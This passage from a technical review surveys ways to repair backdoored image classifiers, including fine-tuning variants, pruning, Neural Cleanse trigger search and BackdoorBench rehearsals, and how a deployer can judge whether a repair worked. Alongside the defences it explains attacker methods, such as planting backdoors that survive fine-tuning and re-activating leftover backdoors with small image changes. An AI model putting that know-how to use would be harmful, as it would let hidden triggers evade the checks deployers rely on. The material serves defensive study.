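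The table gives averages for the four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

| What the defender trains | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.68% | 89.94% |
| The final classifier only | 94.35% | 90.91% |
| The whole network | 92.61% | 74.36% |
| The whole network, with the classifier reset to random weights first | 93.64% | 52.60% |
| Everything except the classifier, which is reset and then left alone | 91.81% | 15.11% |

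Min and colleagues explain the failure using the network's features, which are the numbers passed to the final classifier. They plotted these for ordinary and triggered images in a network with a Blended backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the triggered images formed their own group, apart from real members of the attacker's chosen class. Retraining the classifier can reassign such a group. At 1%, the triggered images were mixed in with real members of the class, so the classifier cannot separate them until the earlier layers change.

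The plots are only suggestive, because reducing hundreds of numbers per image to two dimensions can distort the distances between groups. The last row of the table is better evidence. Freezing a classifier with random weights forces the earlier layers to produce new features that suit it, and doing so removed much more of the backdoor than training the whole network did. However, a backdoor planted with correctly labelled images still succeeded 65% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%.

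Their proposed method, feature shift tuning, resets the classifier and trains everything, but penalises any return to the old classifier weights:

minimise over θ and w: L(θ, w) + α⟨w, w₀⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖

Here θ stands for the earlier layers, w for the classifier's weights and w₀ for their values in the model the deployer received. L is the loss on the trusted data, and α now sets the strength of the penalty. The inner product ⟨w, w₀⟩ multiplies matching weights and sums the results. For a classifier with just two weights, 3 and 4, keeping them gives 9 + 16 = 25, changing them to 4 and −3 gives 0, and reversing their signs gives −25. With α = 0.2, these choices add 5, 0 and −5 to the loss. The network can still use the old weights if the trusted data requires it, but the penalty favors different ones. The condition on the length ‖w‖ stops training from lowering the penalty indefinitely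 by enlarging the reversed weights.

With 2% of the training images, a learning rate of 0.01 and ten passes, the method reduced average attack success on CIFAR-10 from 87.81% to 0.52%, while clean accuracy fell by one percentage point. The average covers 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate, including an attack designed to keep triggered and ordinary features mixed. In tests of two attacks with only 50 images, overall attack success was below 2%.

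Clean accuracy fell more for a larger model. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a pre-trained vision transformer dropped from 85.22% to 79.67%. The method also needs adjusting to the network's design. VGG19's classifier has several layers, and applying the penalty to only the last one left the backdoor in place.

Training only the classifier was the better choice for heavily poisoned models, but these results show that doing so is risky because the deployer doesn't know the poisoning rate.

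### Moving further from the starting weights

Feature shift tuning moves the classifier away from its old weights. Other methods apply the same idea more widely, since ordinary fine-tuning changes so little. Zhu, Wei and colleagues noticed that neurons involved in a backdoor tend to have large weights, and they designed a form of fine-tuning that disturbs large weights most. It is a version of sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that still work after a small disturbance:

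minimise over w: max L(w + δ), where √(Σ(δᵢ/wᵢ)²) ≤ ρ

The disturbance δ is the one that does the most harm within a budget ρ. Dividing each δᵢ by its weight makes it cheap to disturb large weights. The approximate solution is

δᵢ = ρ · wᵢ²gᵢ / √(Σ(wⱼgⱼ)²)

where g is the gradient of the loss. If two weights of 3 and 0.2 have equal gradients, the larger one moves (3/0.2)² = 225 times as far. At each step, the method computes δ, measures the gradient at w + δ and uses that gradient to update w.

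Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, sharpness-aware fine-tuning with 5% of the training data reduced average attack success from 95.71% to 2.47%, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 38.81%. Clean accuracy was 92.10% after sharpness-aware fine-tuning and 91.83% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, a neuron that is dormant on every trusted input has a gradient of zero, so the formula does not disturb its weights, no matter how large they are. This is a reason to prune first and then use sharpness-aware fine-tuning instead of ordinary fine-tuning, a combination that Zhu, Wei and colleagues also support.

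Lin and colleagues use a related penalty after their own pruning stage because they found that ordinary fine-tuning can partly restore a backdoor. They set suspect weights to zero but leave them in the network, so fine-tuning can make them grow again. Removing whole channels rules out that route, provided the software doesn't update the channels that the deployer has removed. Lin and colleagues had also found that neurons in backdoored networks have larger gradients than those in clean ones when the network unlearns its task. They therefore add the size of the gradient to the loss:

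L(θ) + λ‖∇L(θ)‖

Minimising this favours weights where the loss is low and also changes slowly.

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, tested directly whether moving further would help. They fine-tuned four backdoored networks on all the clean data they had, then tried weights along the straight line from the original weights θ₀ through the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

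θ(t) = θ₀ + t(θ₁ − θ₀)

From t = 0 to t = 1, the loss on clean images fell, but the backdoor kept working in three of the four networks. Just beyond t = 1, attack success dropped sharply while the clean loss hardly changed. Fine-tuning had moved in a useful direction but stopped too early, because going further would hardly have improved its objective.

Their method, D3, makes distance the goal:

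minimise over θ: −‖θₛ − θₛ₀‖ + λ · max(0, L(θ) − ε)

Here θₛ is a chosen part of the weights, normally the linear layers, and θₛ₀ is its original value. The first term rewards distance between the two. The second applies only when the clean loss L exceeds ε, which is set to 0.1, roughly the loss of a model that gives the right class a probability of 90%. D3 also holds the overall size of θₛ fixed, because scaling the weights up could increase the distance without changing any of the model's answers.

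On CIFAR-10, D3 reduced the success rate of a Blended backdoor attack from 99.92% to 0.22%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.47% to 92.29%. Ordinary fine-tuning left the attack's success rate at 96.11%. D3 also worked at a poisoning rate of 1%, leaving success rates between 0.24% and 1.28% for the three attacks tested. Artificially generated images worked nearly as well as real ones for the repair, which would help a deployer who struggles to collect trusted data.

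Raising λ to protect accuracy can weaken the defense. When Wei and colleagues raised it from 10 to 40, attack success for the Blended backdoor rose from 0.22% to 23.36%, while clean accuracy improved by only half a percentage point.

An attacker who controls training can prepare for fine-tuning by planting the backdoor with sharpness-aware minimisation, so that it survives small changes to the weights. Wei and colleagues tested three repairs against backdoors planted this way, and the table shows attack success after repair in the hardest case. The WaNet attack uses a slight warping of the image as its trigger.

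| Backdoor | No repair | Ordinary fine-tuning | Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 95.60% | 71.24% | 54.79% | 1.24% |
| Blended | 99.78% | 82.17% | 91.93% | 2.74% |
| WaNet | 96.13% | 21.38% | 18.87% | 1.48% |

D3 did far better than the other two because it keeps moving the weights until the clean loss prevents further movement. However, this attack was designed to resist fine-tuning in general, and an attacker who trained specifically against D3 might do better.

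### Copying a fine-tuned teacher

Li, Lyu and colleagues proposed attention distillation, which uses two copies of the poisoned network. The deployer first fine-tunes one copy, the teacher, on the trusted data, then trains the other, the student, to classify the same images correctly while responding most strongly to the same parts of each image as the teacher.

An attention map records where a layer is concentrating. For each position in the image, it adds up the squared activations of all the channels:

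A = Σ |Fᵢ|²

where Fᵢ is the activation grid of channel i. The student's loss is

L + β Σ ‖Aₜ/‖Aₜ‖ − Aₛ/‖Aₛ‖‖

where Aₜ and Aₛ are the maps of the teacher and the student, the sum is over several layers, and β sets how strongly the student must imitate the teacher. Dividing each map by its length means that only the pattern matters, not the overall level of activation.

In tests of six attacks with 5% of the training data, the method reduced average attack success from 99.04% to 7.22%. Fine-tuning alone left it at 37.36%, and fine-pruning left it at 67.00%. All three methods lowered clean accuracy by about three points. Li, Lyu and colleagues suspect that fine-pruning did badly because their network has few neurons in its last convolutional layer, so backdoor and ordinary neurons overlap heavily. They used a different β for each attack, which weakens their own result because a deployer doesn't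 know the attack.

Attention distillation depends heavily on the quality of the teacher. Xu and colleagues at first found that it removed none of 14 backdoors, because they had fine-tuned the teacher at a learning rate that leaves the backdoor intact, and the student copied a poisoned model. When they used a teacher fine-tuned at a rate that removes the backdoor, distillation removed 13 of the 14. But a deployer who can produce such a teacher could use it directly, unless the student turns out to be more accurate.

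### Forgetting and relearning

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, deal with the small gradients by making the model perform badly on purpose. A model that already classifies the trusted images correctly has little to learn from them, but one that has to learn wrong labels must change a lot. The method has two stages:

1. Forgetting. The deployer gives each image in a small clean set a random wrong label and trains the model on the result, drawing new wrong labels for every pass. With ten classes, this stops when accuracy on the correct labels falls below 20%.
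2. Recovery. The deployer trains the model on correctly labelled clean images until its accuracy returns.

The trusted data contains examples of the ordinary task but not of the backdoor, so recovery should restore only the ordinary task. Recovery is also much faster than training from scratch, because forgetting mainly changes the layers near the output. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data for recovery, a ResNet-18 repaired this way reached 91.43% clean accuracy, while one trained from scratch on the same amount of data reached 71.79%.

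Zhu, Tang and colleagues score a repair by its fidelity:

fidelity = (clean accuracy after − attack success after) ÷ clean accuracy before

One test used a backdoor whose trigger looks like a reflection in the image. On a ResNet-18, attack success fell from 100% to 2.10% and clean accuracy fell from 93.09% to 92.07%. The resulting fidelity was (92.07 − 2.10)/93.09 = 96.65%, compared with 85.26% for fine-pruning on the same task.

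Selective Amnesia's advantage grew as the trusted dataset shrank. Against a different backdoor on CIFAR-10, its fidelity fell from about 96% with 10% of the training data to 85% with 0.1%, or 50 images, while attention distillation's fell from 81% to 19%. On image models from one round of TrojAI, the competition attached to IARPA's research programme on backdoors, Selective Amnesia averaged 90% fidelity with about 0.1% of the training data, compared with 71% for fine-pruning.

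Fine-tuning can't change a completely dormant neuron, whether the labels are right or wrong. The good results suggest that either few backdoor neurons are completely dormant or the rest of the network changes enough to disconnect them. Backdoors planted with correctly labelled images were harder to remove, although attack success still fell from around 90% or more to below 10%.

### Why results for the same repair differ

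Published figures for fine-pruning vary so much that its place in any ranking means little. Two papers, one by Zhu, Wei and colleagues and the other by Wei and colleagues, tested it on CIFAR-10 with the same network design, PreAct-ResNet18, and 5% of the training data. The table shows the attack success rate that remained after repair for the seven attacks that appear in both papers.

| Attack | Fine-tuning, Zhu, Wei and colleagues | Fine-tuning, Wei and colleagues | Fine-pruning, Zhu, Wei and colleagues | Fine-pruning, Wei and colleagues |
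|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 1.70% | 1.48% | 0.84% | 57.13% |
| Blended | 82.22% | 96.11% | 8.32% | 99.26% |
| Input-aware (a different trigger for each image) | 65.85% | 1.72% | 10.95% | 0.04% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 93.89% | 78.44% | 21.32% | 98.97% |
| SIG (faint stripes, correct labels) | 5.74% | 2.37% | 7.06% | 26.20% |
| SSBA (invisible, different for each image) | 90.04% | 74.79% | 20.27% | 83.50% |
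| WaNet | 1.26% | 17.10% | 0.66% | 1.09% |
| Average | 48.67% | 38.86% | 9.92% | 52.31% |

Fine-pruning is far better than fine-tuning in one paper and worse in the other. The two teams did not repair identical models, since clean accuracy and attack success before repair differ slightly. They may also have used different settings for pruning or fine-tuning.

The same fine-tuning can work much better on some backdoored models than on others. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two sets of backdoored models with the settings of the BackdoorBench test suite. Afterwards, the attack success rate averaged 1.5% on the models supplied with the suite and 36.9% on the models Xu's team had trained. Against a second attack in the suite, BackdoorBench's versions of fine-tuning, attention distillation and fine-pruning all failed on each of eight models.

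A more recent comparison, *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), gave every method 5% of the training data. Fine-pruning preserved clean accuracy but left an attack success rate of about 32%. Attention distillation removed at least as much of the backdoor as the best of the other methods, but it reduced clean accuracy to 64.5%, which is too low for most uses. The paper's own method identifies the attacker's target class, then changes only 8,000 to 16,000 parameters. When it identified the class correctly, the remaining attack success rate was 19.9%.

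A deployer can get a more relevant figure by planting a backdoor in a network of the same design and trying the settings on it, as Wu and Wang advise. The test should use a low poisoning rate, because settings that remove a backdoor planted with many poisoned images may do nothing against one planted with a few hundred.

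## Checking whether the backdoor is gone and what the repair cost

Researchers can measure an attack success rate because they planted the backdoor and know its trigger. A deployer has only ordinary images, which the model classified well even before the repair, so high accuracy on them does not show that the backdoor is gone. The deployer can search the model for a pattern that acts like a trigger, test the repair on models it has poisoned itself, and compare accuracy before and after the repair. None of these checks directly measures how often the real trigger still works.

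### Reconstructing a candidate trigger

Adding a small square to each stop sign image is enough to make a backdoored model classify them all as speed-limit signs, whereas without the backdoor much of each image would need repainting. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to search for backdoors. For each class, the method looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign nearly all trusted images to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest, it is probably the attacker's target.

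The patch consists of a pattern of colours Δ and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Adding it to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

so a pixel with m = 1 takes the patch's colour and a pixel with m = 0 stays as it was. For each class y, the search solves

minimise over m and Δ: L(y, f(x′)) + λ Σ m

where f(x′) is the model's output and L is the loss when y counts as the right answer. The sum of the mask values is the size of the patch. The method adjusts λ as it goes, so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images.

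An anomaly index then picks out unusually small patches:

anomaly index = |size − median size| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance of the patch sizes from their median. Suppose the patches for a road-sign reader's nine classes measure 12, 52, 55, 58, 60, 62, 65, 68 and 72 pixels. The median is 60 and the MAD is 5, so the smallest patch has an index of 48/(1.4826 × 5), or about 6.5. Wang and colleagues treat a small patch with an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

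All six poisoned networks in the study scored above 3, and the clean versions scored below 2. On traffic signs, the real trigger covered 16 pixels, and the reconstructed one covered 14.7 in the same place. The match was much worse for two face networks whose attacker had designed the trigger around particular neurons. In one, the real trigger covered 3,481 pixels, but the search found a 311-pixel patch in a different part of the image.

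Wang and colleagues also looked for backdoors that their search would miss:

- Large triggers need large patches, so they don't stand out. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, this happened once the square was bigger than 14 by 14.
- If many classes have a backdoor, a small patch is no longer unusual. The limit was eight of the 43 traffic-sign classes.
- If several triggers lead to the same class, one search finds only one of them. With nine triggers, three rounds of searching and repairing brought them all below 5% attack success.
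- A trigger may work only on images from certain classes. Finding it means searching every pair of classes, which for 43 classes is 1,806 searches instead of 43.

The stop-sign backdoor from *BadNets* may belong to the last group, since all its poisoned images were stop signs.

### What a negative search shows

Later tests found more misses, as well as false alarms. Xu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on 50 models without a working backdoor. In their results, it reported a backdoor in 16 of them (32%).

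The misses are worst for backdoors planted with correctly labelled images. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhenqian Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) repaired CIFAR-10 networks with Neural Cleanse, but two such backdoors still worked 99.57% and 80.88% of the time. BTI-DBF, a newer reconstruction method, removed the second, but the first still worked 83.26% of the time. (A different Zhu team proposed sharpness-aware fine-tuning.)

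Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a backdoor and the search flags 80 of them. It also wrongly flags 288 of the 900 clean models (32%). Of the 632 models it doesn't flag, 20 have a backdoor, so a negative result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 10% to about 3%. A positive result raises it only to 22% (80 of 368). If the attacker has chosen a trigger that the search cannot detect, the search will flag poisoned models no more often than clean ones, and a negative result will leave the probability at 10%.

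Checking that a trigger reconstructed before the repair no longer works afterwards doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. In one of the two face networks, Wang and colleagues pruned the neurons that responded most to the reconstructed trigger. That trigger then worked only 10.1% of the time, but the real one still worked 87.3% of the time. The check is also circular if the deployer used the reconstructed trigger in the repair, because the repair trained the model on the pattern being tested. Running a new trigger search on the repaired model avoids this circularity.

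A reconstructed trigger is more useful for retraining a model than for testing it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each network for one pass with the reconstructed trigger added to a fifth of the images, keeping the correct labels. In their four *BadNets* networks, the real trigger's success rate fell to between 0.14% and 6.70%. It stayed above 93% after the same training without the added trigger. A deployer can retrain this way for every class without deciding whether the model has a backdoor. When all 43 traffic-sign classes had a backdoor, this reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

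### Rehearsing the repair with BackdoorBench

In a rehearsal, the test on a deliberately poisoned model that Wu and Wang advise, the deployer can measure attack success directly. BackdoorBench supplies code for this, covering 20 attacks and 32 defences. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, used it to run 12 attacks against 16 defences, with four datasets and four network designs, for a total of 11,492 results. For repairs, the protocol is:

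1. Poison the training set at a rate of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 10%.
2. Train a network on it.
3. Repair the network with a small set of clean images, typically 5% of the training set.
4. Measure clean accuracy, attack success and robust accuracy on test images.

Robust accuracy is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. After some repairs, the model no longer predicted the attacker's class for these images but predicted another wrong class instead. Such repairs were least common on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and most common on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200.

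The suite's defence effectiveness rating, which the 2023 sharpness-aware fine-tuning paper by Zhu and colleagues introduced, combines the first two measures:

rating = ½ × [max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1]

In the 2018 speech network, fine-pruning reduced attack success from 77.0% to 2.0% and clean accuracy from 99.0% to 98.8%. The repair's rating is ½ × (0.750 − 0.002 + 1) = 0.874. A perfect repair scores 1 if the backdoor always worked beforehand, and doing nothing scores 0.5.

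The rating is unsuitable as a pass mark for deployment because it measures how far attack success fell, not how much remains. A repair that reduced attack success from 100% to 25% with the same loss of accuracy would also score 0.874, although the trigger would still work a quarter of the time. A repair that removed the backdoor by cutting the model's accuracy from 90% to 10% would score 0.6, which is higher than the score for no repair.

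The results also suggest which backdoors to rehearse. The attack success remaining after fine-tuning, fine-pruning, attention distillation or Neural Cleanse first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. For one attack, Wu and colleagues found that the model poisoned at 5% already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, compared with 92% for the model poisoned at 10%, so fine-tuning changed the 5% model much less. Backdoors may therefore be hardest to remove at intermediate poisoning rates, and a rehearsal should cover several rates instead of only the lowest.

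The rehearsal should also use the deployer's own kind of data. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that more than 73% of the defences had been tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. Only about 20% had been tested on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In their own experiments on ImageNet-1K, only Meta-Sift kept attack success low and accuracy high, but that result depends on having the training set. The other methods either left the backdoor working or severely reduced the model's accuracy.

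### How much accuracy the repair costs any model

Most of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed do not discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor. This omission matters to anyone deploying a model, since the model may well be clean. It also makes the published drops in accuracy hard to interpret, because they could come from removing the backdoor or simply from pruning and retraining.

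Xu and colleagues measured the second part with a comparison model. It had the same design, settings and random seed as the poisoned model, but they trained it with the original images in place of the poisoned ones. Up to ten poisoned images remained because BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning rate of zero. The researchers then put both models through the same repair. The table gives averages for up to 11 pairs of models with the *BadNets* attack on CIFAR-10.

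| Repair | Accuracy lost, poisoned models | Accuracy lost, comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 points | 0.13 points |
| Attention distillation | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| SAU (a relative of I-BAU) | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

Fine-pruning lowered the comparison models' scores by about a point, a loss that doesn't show in the poisoned models, whose scores rose slightly. The poisoned models had started 2.06 points lower, so they had more to gain from the extra training, and they still ended up 0.80 points behind. Xu and colleagues do not calculate how much of the remaining difference comes from removing the backdoor, because their two ways of adjusting for the lower start gave opposite answers.

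If p is the probability that the model has a backdoor, the expected cost of the repair is

(1 − p) × loss in a clean model + p × loss in a poisoned model

For fine-pruning and p = 10%, this gives a loss of 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × (−0.22), or about 0.9 points. That is a modest loss for a precaution, and the deployer couldn't detect it with 500 test images, where the margin of error is ±2.6 points.

A deployer can't make an exact comparison model without knowing which images are poisoned. Xu and colleagues found that, for some repairs, an independently trained clean model of the same design is a fair substitute. Using it gave an average error of between 0.12 and 0.68 points for fine-tuning, attention distillation, fine-pruning and SAU. The error was at least 1.58 points for the other repairs in the table, so the deployer would need to average over several models for those.

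### The setting that made repairs look free

Training usually ends with a very low learning rate, which lets the weights settle and raises accuracy. BackdoorBench does this for most attacks. For three others, including WaNet, its configuration file schedules the first reduction for pass 100, but training stops at pass 100. The reduction therefore never happens, and the deployer would receive a slightly under-trained model.

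Xu and colleagues swapped the schedules of WaNet and *BadNets* and changed nothing else. The last column averages fine-tuning, fine-pruning and attention distillation.

| Attack | Learning rate falls during training | Accuracy of comparison models before repair | Change after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | Yes (as supplied) | 93.71% | −0.50 points |
| *BadNets* | No | 91.09% | +2.08 |
| WaNet | No (as supplied) | 91.50% | +1.84 |
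| WaNet | Yes | 94.18% | −0.78 |

The training schedule, not the attack, determined whether the repair raised or lowered accuracy. The faulty schedule left the model undertrained, so fine-tuning raised accuracy by finishing the training. The rating doesn't reflect this because it counts any gain in accuracy as zero.

Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose defences and cite BackdoorBench, and found two whose claim to lose no accuracy depends on the under-trained models. One of the two, by Lin and colleagues, proposes a weight-change method and reports higher average accuracy after the repair than before it. When Xu and colleagues ran the method's code on never-poisoned models trained with the WaNet settings, accuracy rose by 1.11 points with the faulty schedule and fell by 2.59 with the corrected one. A deployer whose model becomes more accurate after a repair has reason to suspect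 that the supplier stopped training too early, and the gain is not evidence that a backdoor has gone.

### Eleven out of eleven, and one out of eight

A rehearsal can also mislead if the deployer trains its test models differently from the supplier. Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning with BackdoorBench's settings removed the *BadNets* backdoor from all 11 models they trained with BackdoorBench, but from only one of the eight they trained with their own code. Both sets had the same trigger and target class, and the repair used the same amount of clean data. Differences in training probably explain the uneven results. BackdoorBench trained for 100 passes at a learning rate of 0.01, and the team's code for 40 passes at 0.1. The poisoning rate also differed, at 10% for the BackdoorBench models and 5% for the others.

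To find the cause, Xu and colleagues trained three new models in their own code with BackdoorBench's learning rate and number of passes. Fine-tuning then reduced the average attack success to 2.0%. When they changed the learning rate but kept 40 passes, fine-tuning worked on one model out of three. The learning rate alone is therefore not the cause, and they do not identify one.

Fine-pruning only the last convolutional layer, as in the 2018 method, was just as sensitive to how the model had been trained. It failed in all 88 attempts on the team's original models, at every pruning level from 10% to 95%, but worked on the three models trained with BackdoorBench's procedure. Pruning 30% of the channels in all the larger layers worked on both groups. A deployer who doesn't know the supplier's training settings therefore has good reason to prune more than one layer and to rehearse the repair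 on models trained in several ways.

To make a rehearsal more reliable, the deployer should check that each planted backdoor works before repairing it, since three of Xu and colleagues' 11 WaNet models had attack success rates of only 37% to 75%. The deployer should also be cautious about a perfect score, because 11 successes out of 11 are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a repair that fails 24% of the time.

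### Backdoors that come back after brief retraining

A backdoor may remain even when the measured attack success rate is near zero. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024), by the team behind feature shift tuning, tested this by training repaired CIFAR-10 networks for five more passes on 1,000 images. Between one and ten of these images, depending on the attack, carried the trigger and the attacker's label.

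Such a small number of poisoned images should not teach a backdoor to a network that has never had one. Min and colleagues chose the numbers of images for this reason, after finding that ten *BadNets* images noticeably raised attack success even in a clean network. If a repaired network learns the backdoor much faster than a clean one, part of the backdoor must have survived the repair.

The table averages their results for four attacks on ResNet-18 at a poisoning rate of 5%.

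| Network | Attack success after repair | Attack success after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Repaired with the true trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Feature shift tuning | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |

Across all settings, attack success recovered by about 82% on average after Adversarial Neuron Pruning and by about 85% after feature shift tuning, the team's earlier method. For the second row, the team fine-tuned the poisoned network on images with the real trigger and correct labels. A deployer can't do that, but the result shows that a thorough repair is possible.

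Min and colleagues explain the difference by how far each repair moves the weights. They mixed the weights of the poisoned network, θ₀, with those of the repaired one, as Wei and colleagues did when designing D3. For ordinary repairs, attack success exceeded 20% once more than half of the mix came from the poisoned network. For the repair with the true trigger, it stayed low until the poisoned network's share reached about 80%. Ordinary repairs move the weights only slightly past the point where the backdoor stops working, so a little training in the opposite direction brings it back.

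The proposed remedy, path-aware minimisation, makes the repair go further. It uses BTI-DBF to reconstruct the trigger and adds the result to trusted images that keep their correct labels. Before each update, it steps back from the current weights θ towards the poisoned ones:

θ̃ = θ + ρ(θ₀ − θ)/‖θ₀ − θ‖

The method computes the gradient at θ̃ and applies it to θ. The backdoor is stronger at θ̃, so the triggered images cause more errors there and the gradient is larger. Training therefore continues after the backdoor has stopped working at θ. The step size ρ controls how far back θ̃ is from θ.

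In the same four tests, attack success after relearning was 4.6%, and the repair lowered accuracy by about two points. On Tiny ImageNet, attack success was 7.5% and accuracy fell by nearly five points. Min and colleagues set ρ to different values for different attacks, which a deployer couldn't do, although they suggest choosing the largest value that keeps accuracy above a set limit.

### The 2026 retest

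Path-aware minimisation depends on reconstructing the trigger well, and the 2026 paper by Zhu and colleagues suggests that this is its weak point. They tested path-aware minimisation on ten attacks, including several whose triggers are hard to separate from ordinary image features. Their own method, BI-BAU, searches for a change to each trusted image instead of trying to recover one trigger. The change must make the poisoned network give the wrong answer, keep the image's real content recognisable and push the network's features in the direction the backdoor uses. BI-BAU then trains the network to classify the changed images correctly, with a penalty on moving weights that the ordinary task needs.

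| Repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success after repair | Attack success after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.32% | 97.00% | – |
| With the true trigger | 87.35% | 0.44% | 10.04% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 86.34% | 17.07% | 51.35% |
| Path-aware minimisation | 83.14% | 12.86% | 45.18% |
| BI-BAU, target class unknown | 84.18% | 3.91% | 12.48% |

BI-BAU works nearly as well as repair with the true trigger, but it lowers accuracy by six points. Against two attacks designed to defeat it, BI-BAU lowered accuracy by about 18 points.

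The relearning test looks less clear-cut in these results. Relearning brought one backdoor, whose trigger looks like a reflection, back to 70.80% even after repair with the true trigger. Results for the same repair also differ between the papers. After Adversarial Neuron Pruning, relearning brought the *BadNets* backdoor back to 100% in the 2024 tests but to only 3.60% in the 2026 tests.

Residue can also be measured in the activations. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) introduced a backdoor existence coefficient, which measures how similarly the neurons involved in the backdoor behave in the poisoned and repaired networks. The coefficient stayed high after many repairs that had lowered attack success, but it does not reliably predict relearning. Zhu and colleagues rescaled it to run from 0 to 1 and measured 0.62 for the *BadNets*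 network repaired with Adversarial Neuron Pruning, whose backdoor barely returned. The same network repaired with SAU scored 0.17, yet its attack success returned to 96.90%. Neither measurement is enough on its own to show that a network is clean, and both require the real trigger.

### Whether relearning is a threat or only a symptom

An attacker who could retrain the deployed model could plant a new backdoor, so they would not need a leftover one. If the deployer keeps the attacker away from the repaired weights and all later training data, relearning mainly indicates that the repair was incomplete.

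The danger is greater if the deployer updates the model with data from upstream. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Min and colleagues, at most 1% of the retraining images were poisoned, and for one attack, one in 1,000 was enough to bring the backdoor back. A contaminated source could easily supply that many without further action by the attacker. This is another reason to repeat the whole procedure after every update.

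Min and colleagues also describe an attack that does not modify the repaired network's weights. It trains a small generator to add a faint change to each triggered image, at most 16 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, so that the repaired network responds as it would after relearning the backdoor. This raised attack success by an average of 66 percentage points. It had little effect on never-poisoned networks, which suggests that it exploits what remains of the backdoor and not just the general weakness of networks to small changes.

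Training the generator for this attack also uses a relearned copy of the repaired network and a copy repaired with the true trigger, which an outsider would not have, although the paper presents the attack as needing only queries to the model. In the paper's transfer test, changes designed for one repair succeeded 32.1% of the time against others. That figure is probably a better guide to what an outsider could do, and it is still too high for a road-sign reader. In the 2026 retest, the attack succeeded 5.75% of the time after BI-BAU and 30.72% after path-aware minimisation.

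A deployer can't run the relearning test on the real backdoor, but it can run the test in its rehearsals, where it knows the trigger. It should also run the test on a network that was never poisoned, because the result means little unless that network's attack success rate stays low. If the model's weights will become public or other teams will fine-tune it, a repair that passes this test is worth losing a few points of accuracy.

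### Deploy, repeat, retrain or reject

The limits the deployer set beforehand should include a minimum accuracy for each class. The deployer can then compare the results with the patterns below.

| Test results | Decision |
|---|---|
| Accuracy is within the limits in every class, the repair removed the rehearsed backdoors, and no search found a candidate trigger | Deploy |
| Some rehearsed backdoors survived | Repeat with a higher learning rate, more layers pruned or another method |
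| A new search on the repaired model finds a small patch that works on fresh images | Repeat, adding the patch to correctly labelled trusted images |
| Accuracy is too low, and a clean comparison model loses about as much | Repeat with a gentler repair or more trusted data |
| Every setting that removes the rehearsed backdoors costs too much accuracy | Retrain if enough clean data is available, otherwise reject |
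| A candidate trigger survives a second repair, or there is separate evidence of tampering | Retrain on clean data, or reject |

The first row supports deployment only if there was no particular reason to suspect the model. The tests cover only the kinds of backdoor that the deployer thought to rehearse and that the search can find, and an attacker may have used another kind. If a mistake could injure someone, the deployer should also screen inputs or have a second system check the model's answers.

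Neural Cleanse often raises false alarms, so a candidate trigger found before the repair should be treated with caution. The deployer can repeat the search with different trusted images and try the patch on new photographs. If a small patch reliably changes the model's answer, the model has a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone planted it. That is a good reason to repair the model, but it does not by itself prove that the supplier is dishonest.

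Deployers can't use accuracy loss to determine whether a model had a backdoor. In Xu and colleagues' tests, poisoned models lost more accuracy than clean ones under fine-tuning and less under fine-pruning, and the differences were too small for most deployers to measure.

The number of repeats also needs a limit. Once the deployer has used the test images to choose among several repairs, they need fresh images to test the final version, which is a reason to set aside some trusted examples from the start.

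## Whether removal can be guaranteed

Tests can't rule out every backdoor, so guaranteeing removal would require a proof. Proofs exist for some simple kinds of model, but their assumptions don't hold for deep image classifiers.

### The attacker chooses the starting point

Liu and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that they had no strong guarantee for fine-pruning. They describe fine-tuning as a continuation of ordinary training, except that the attacker supplies the initial weights. Gradient steps lower the loss on the trusted data until the weights approach a local minimum, where no small change can lower it further. If the attacker supplies weights close to a local minimum where the backdoor still works, fine-tuning can settle there. Pruning changes the starting weights, but an attacker who expects pruning can prepare for that.

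An attacker who sets the weights could also, in principle, prepare a backdoor that appears only after pruning or fine-tuning. A clean test result for the delivered model therefore doesn't show that the repaired model is free of backdoors.

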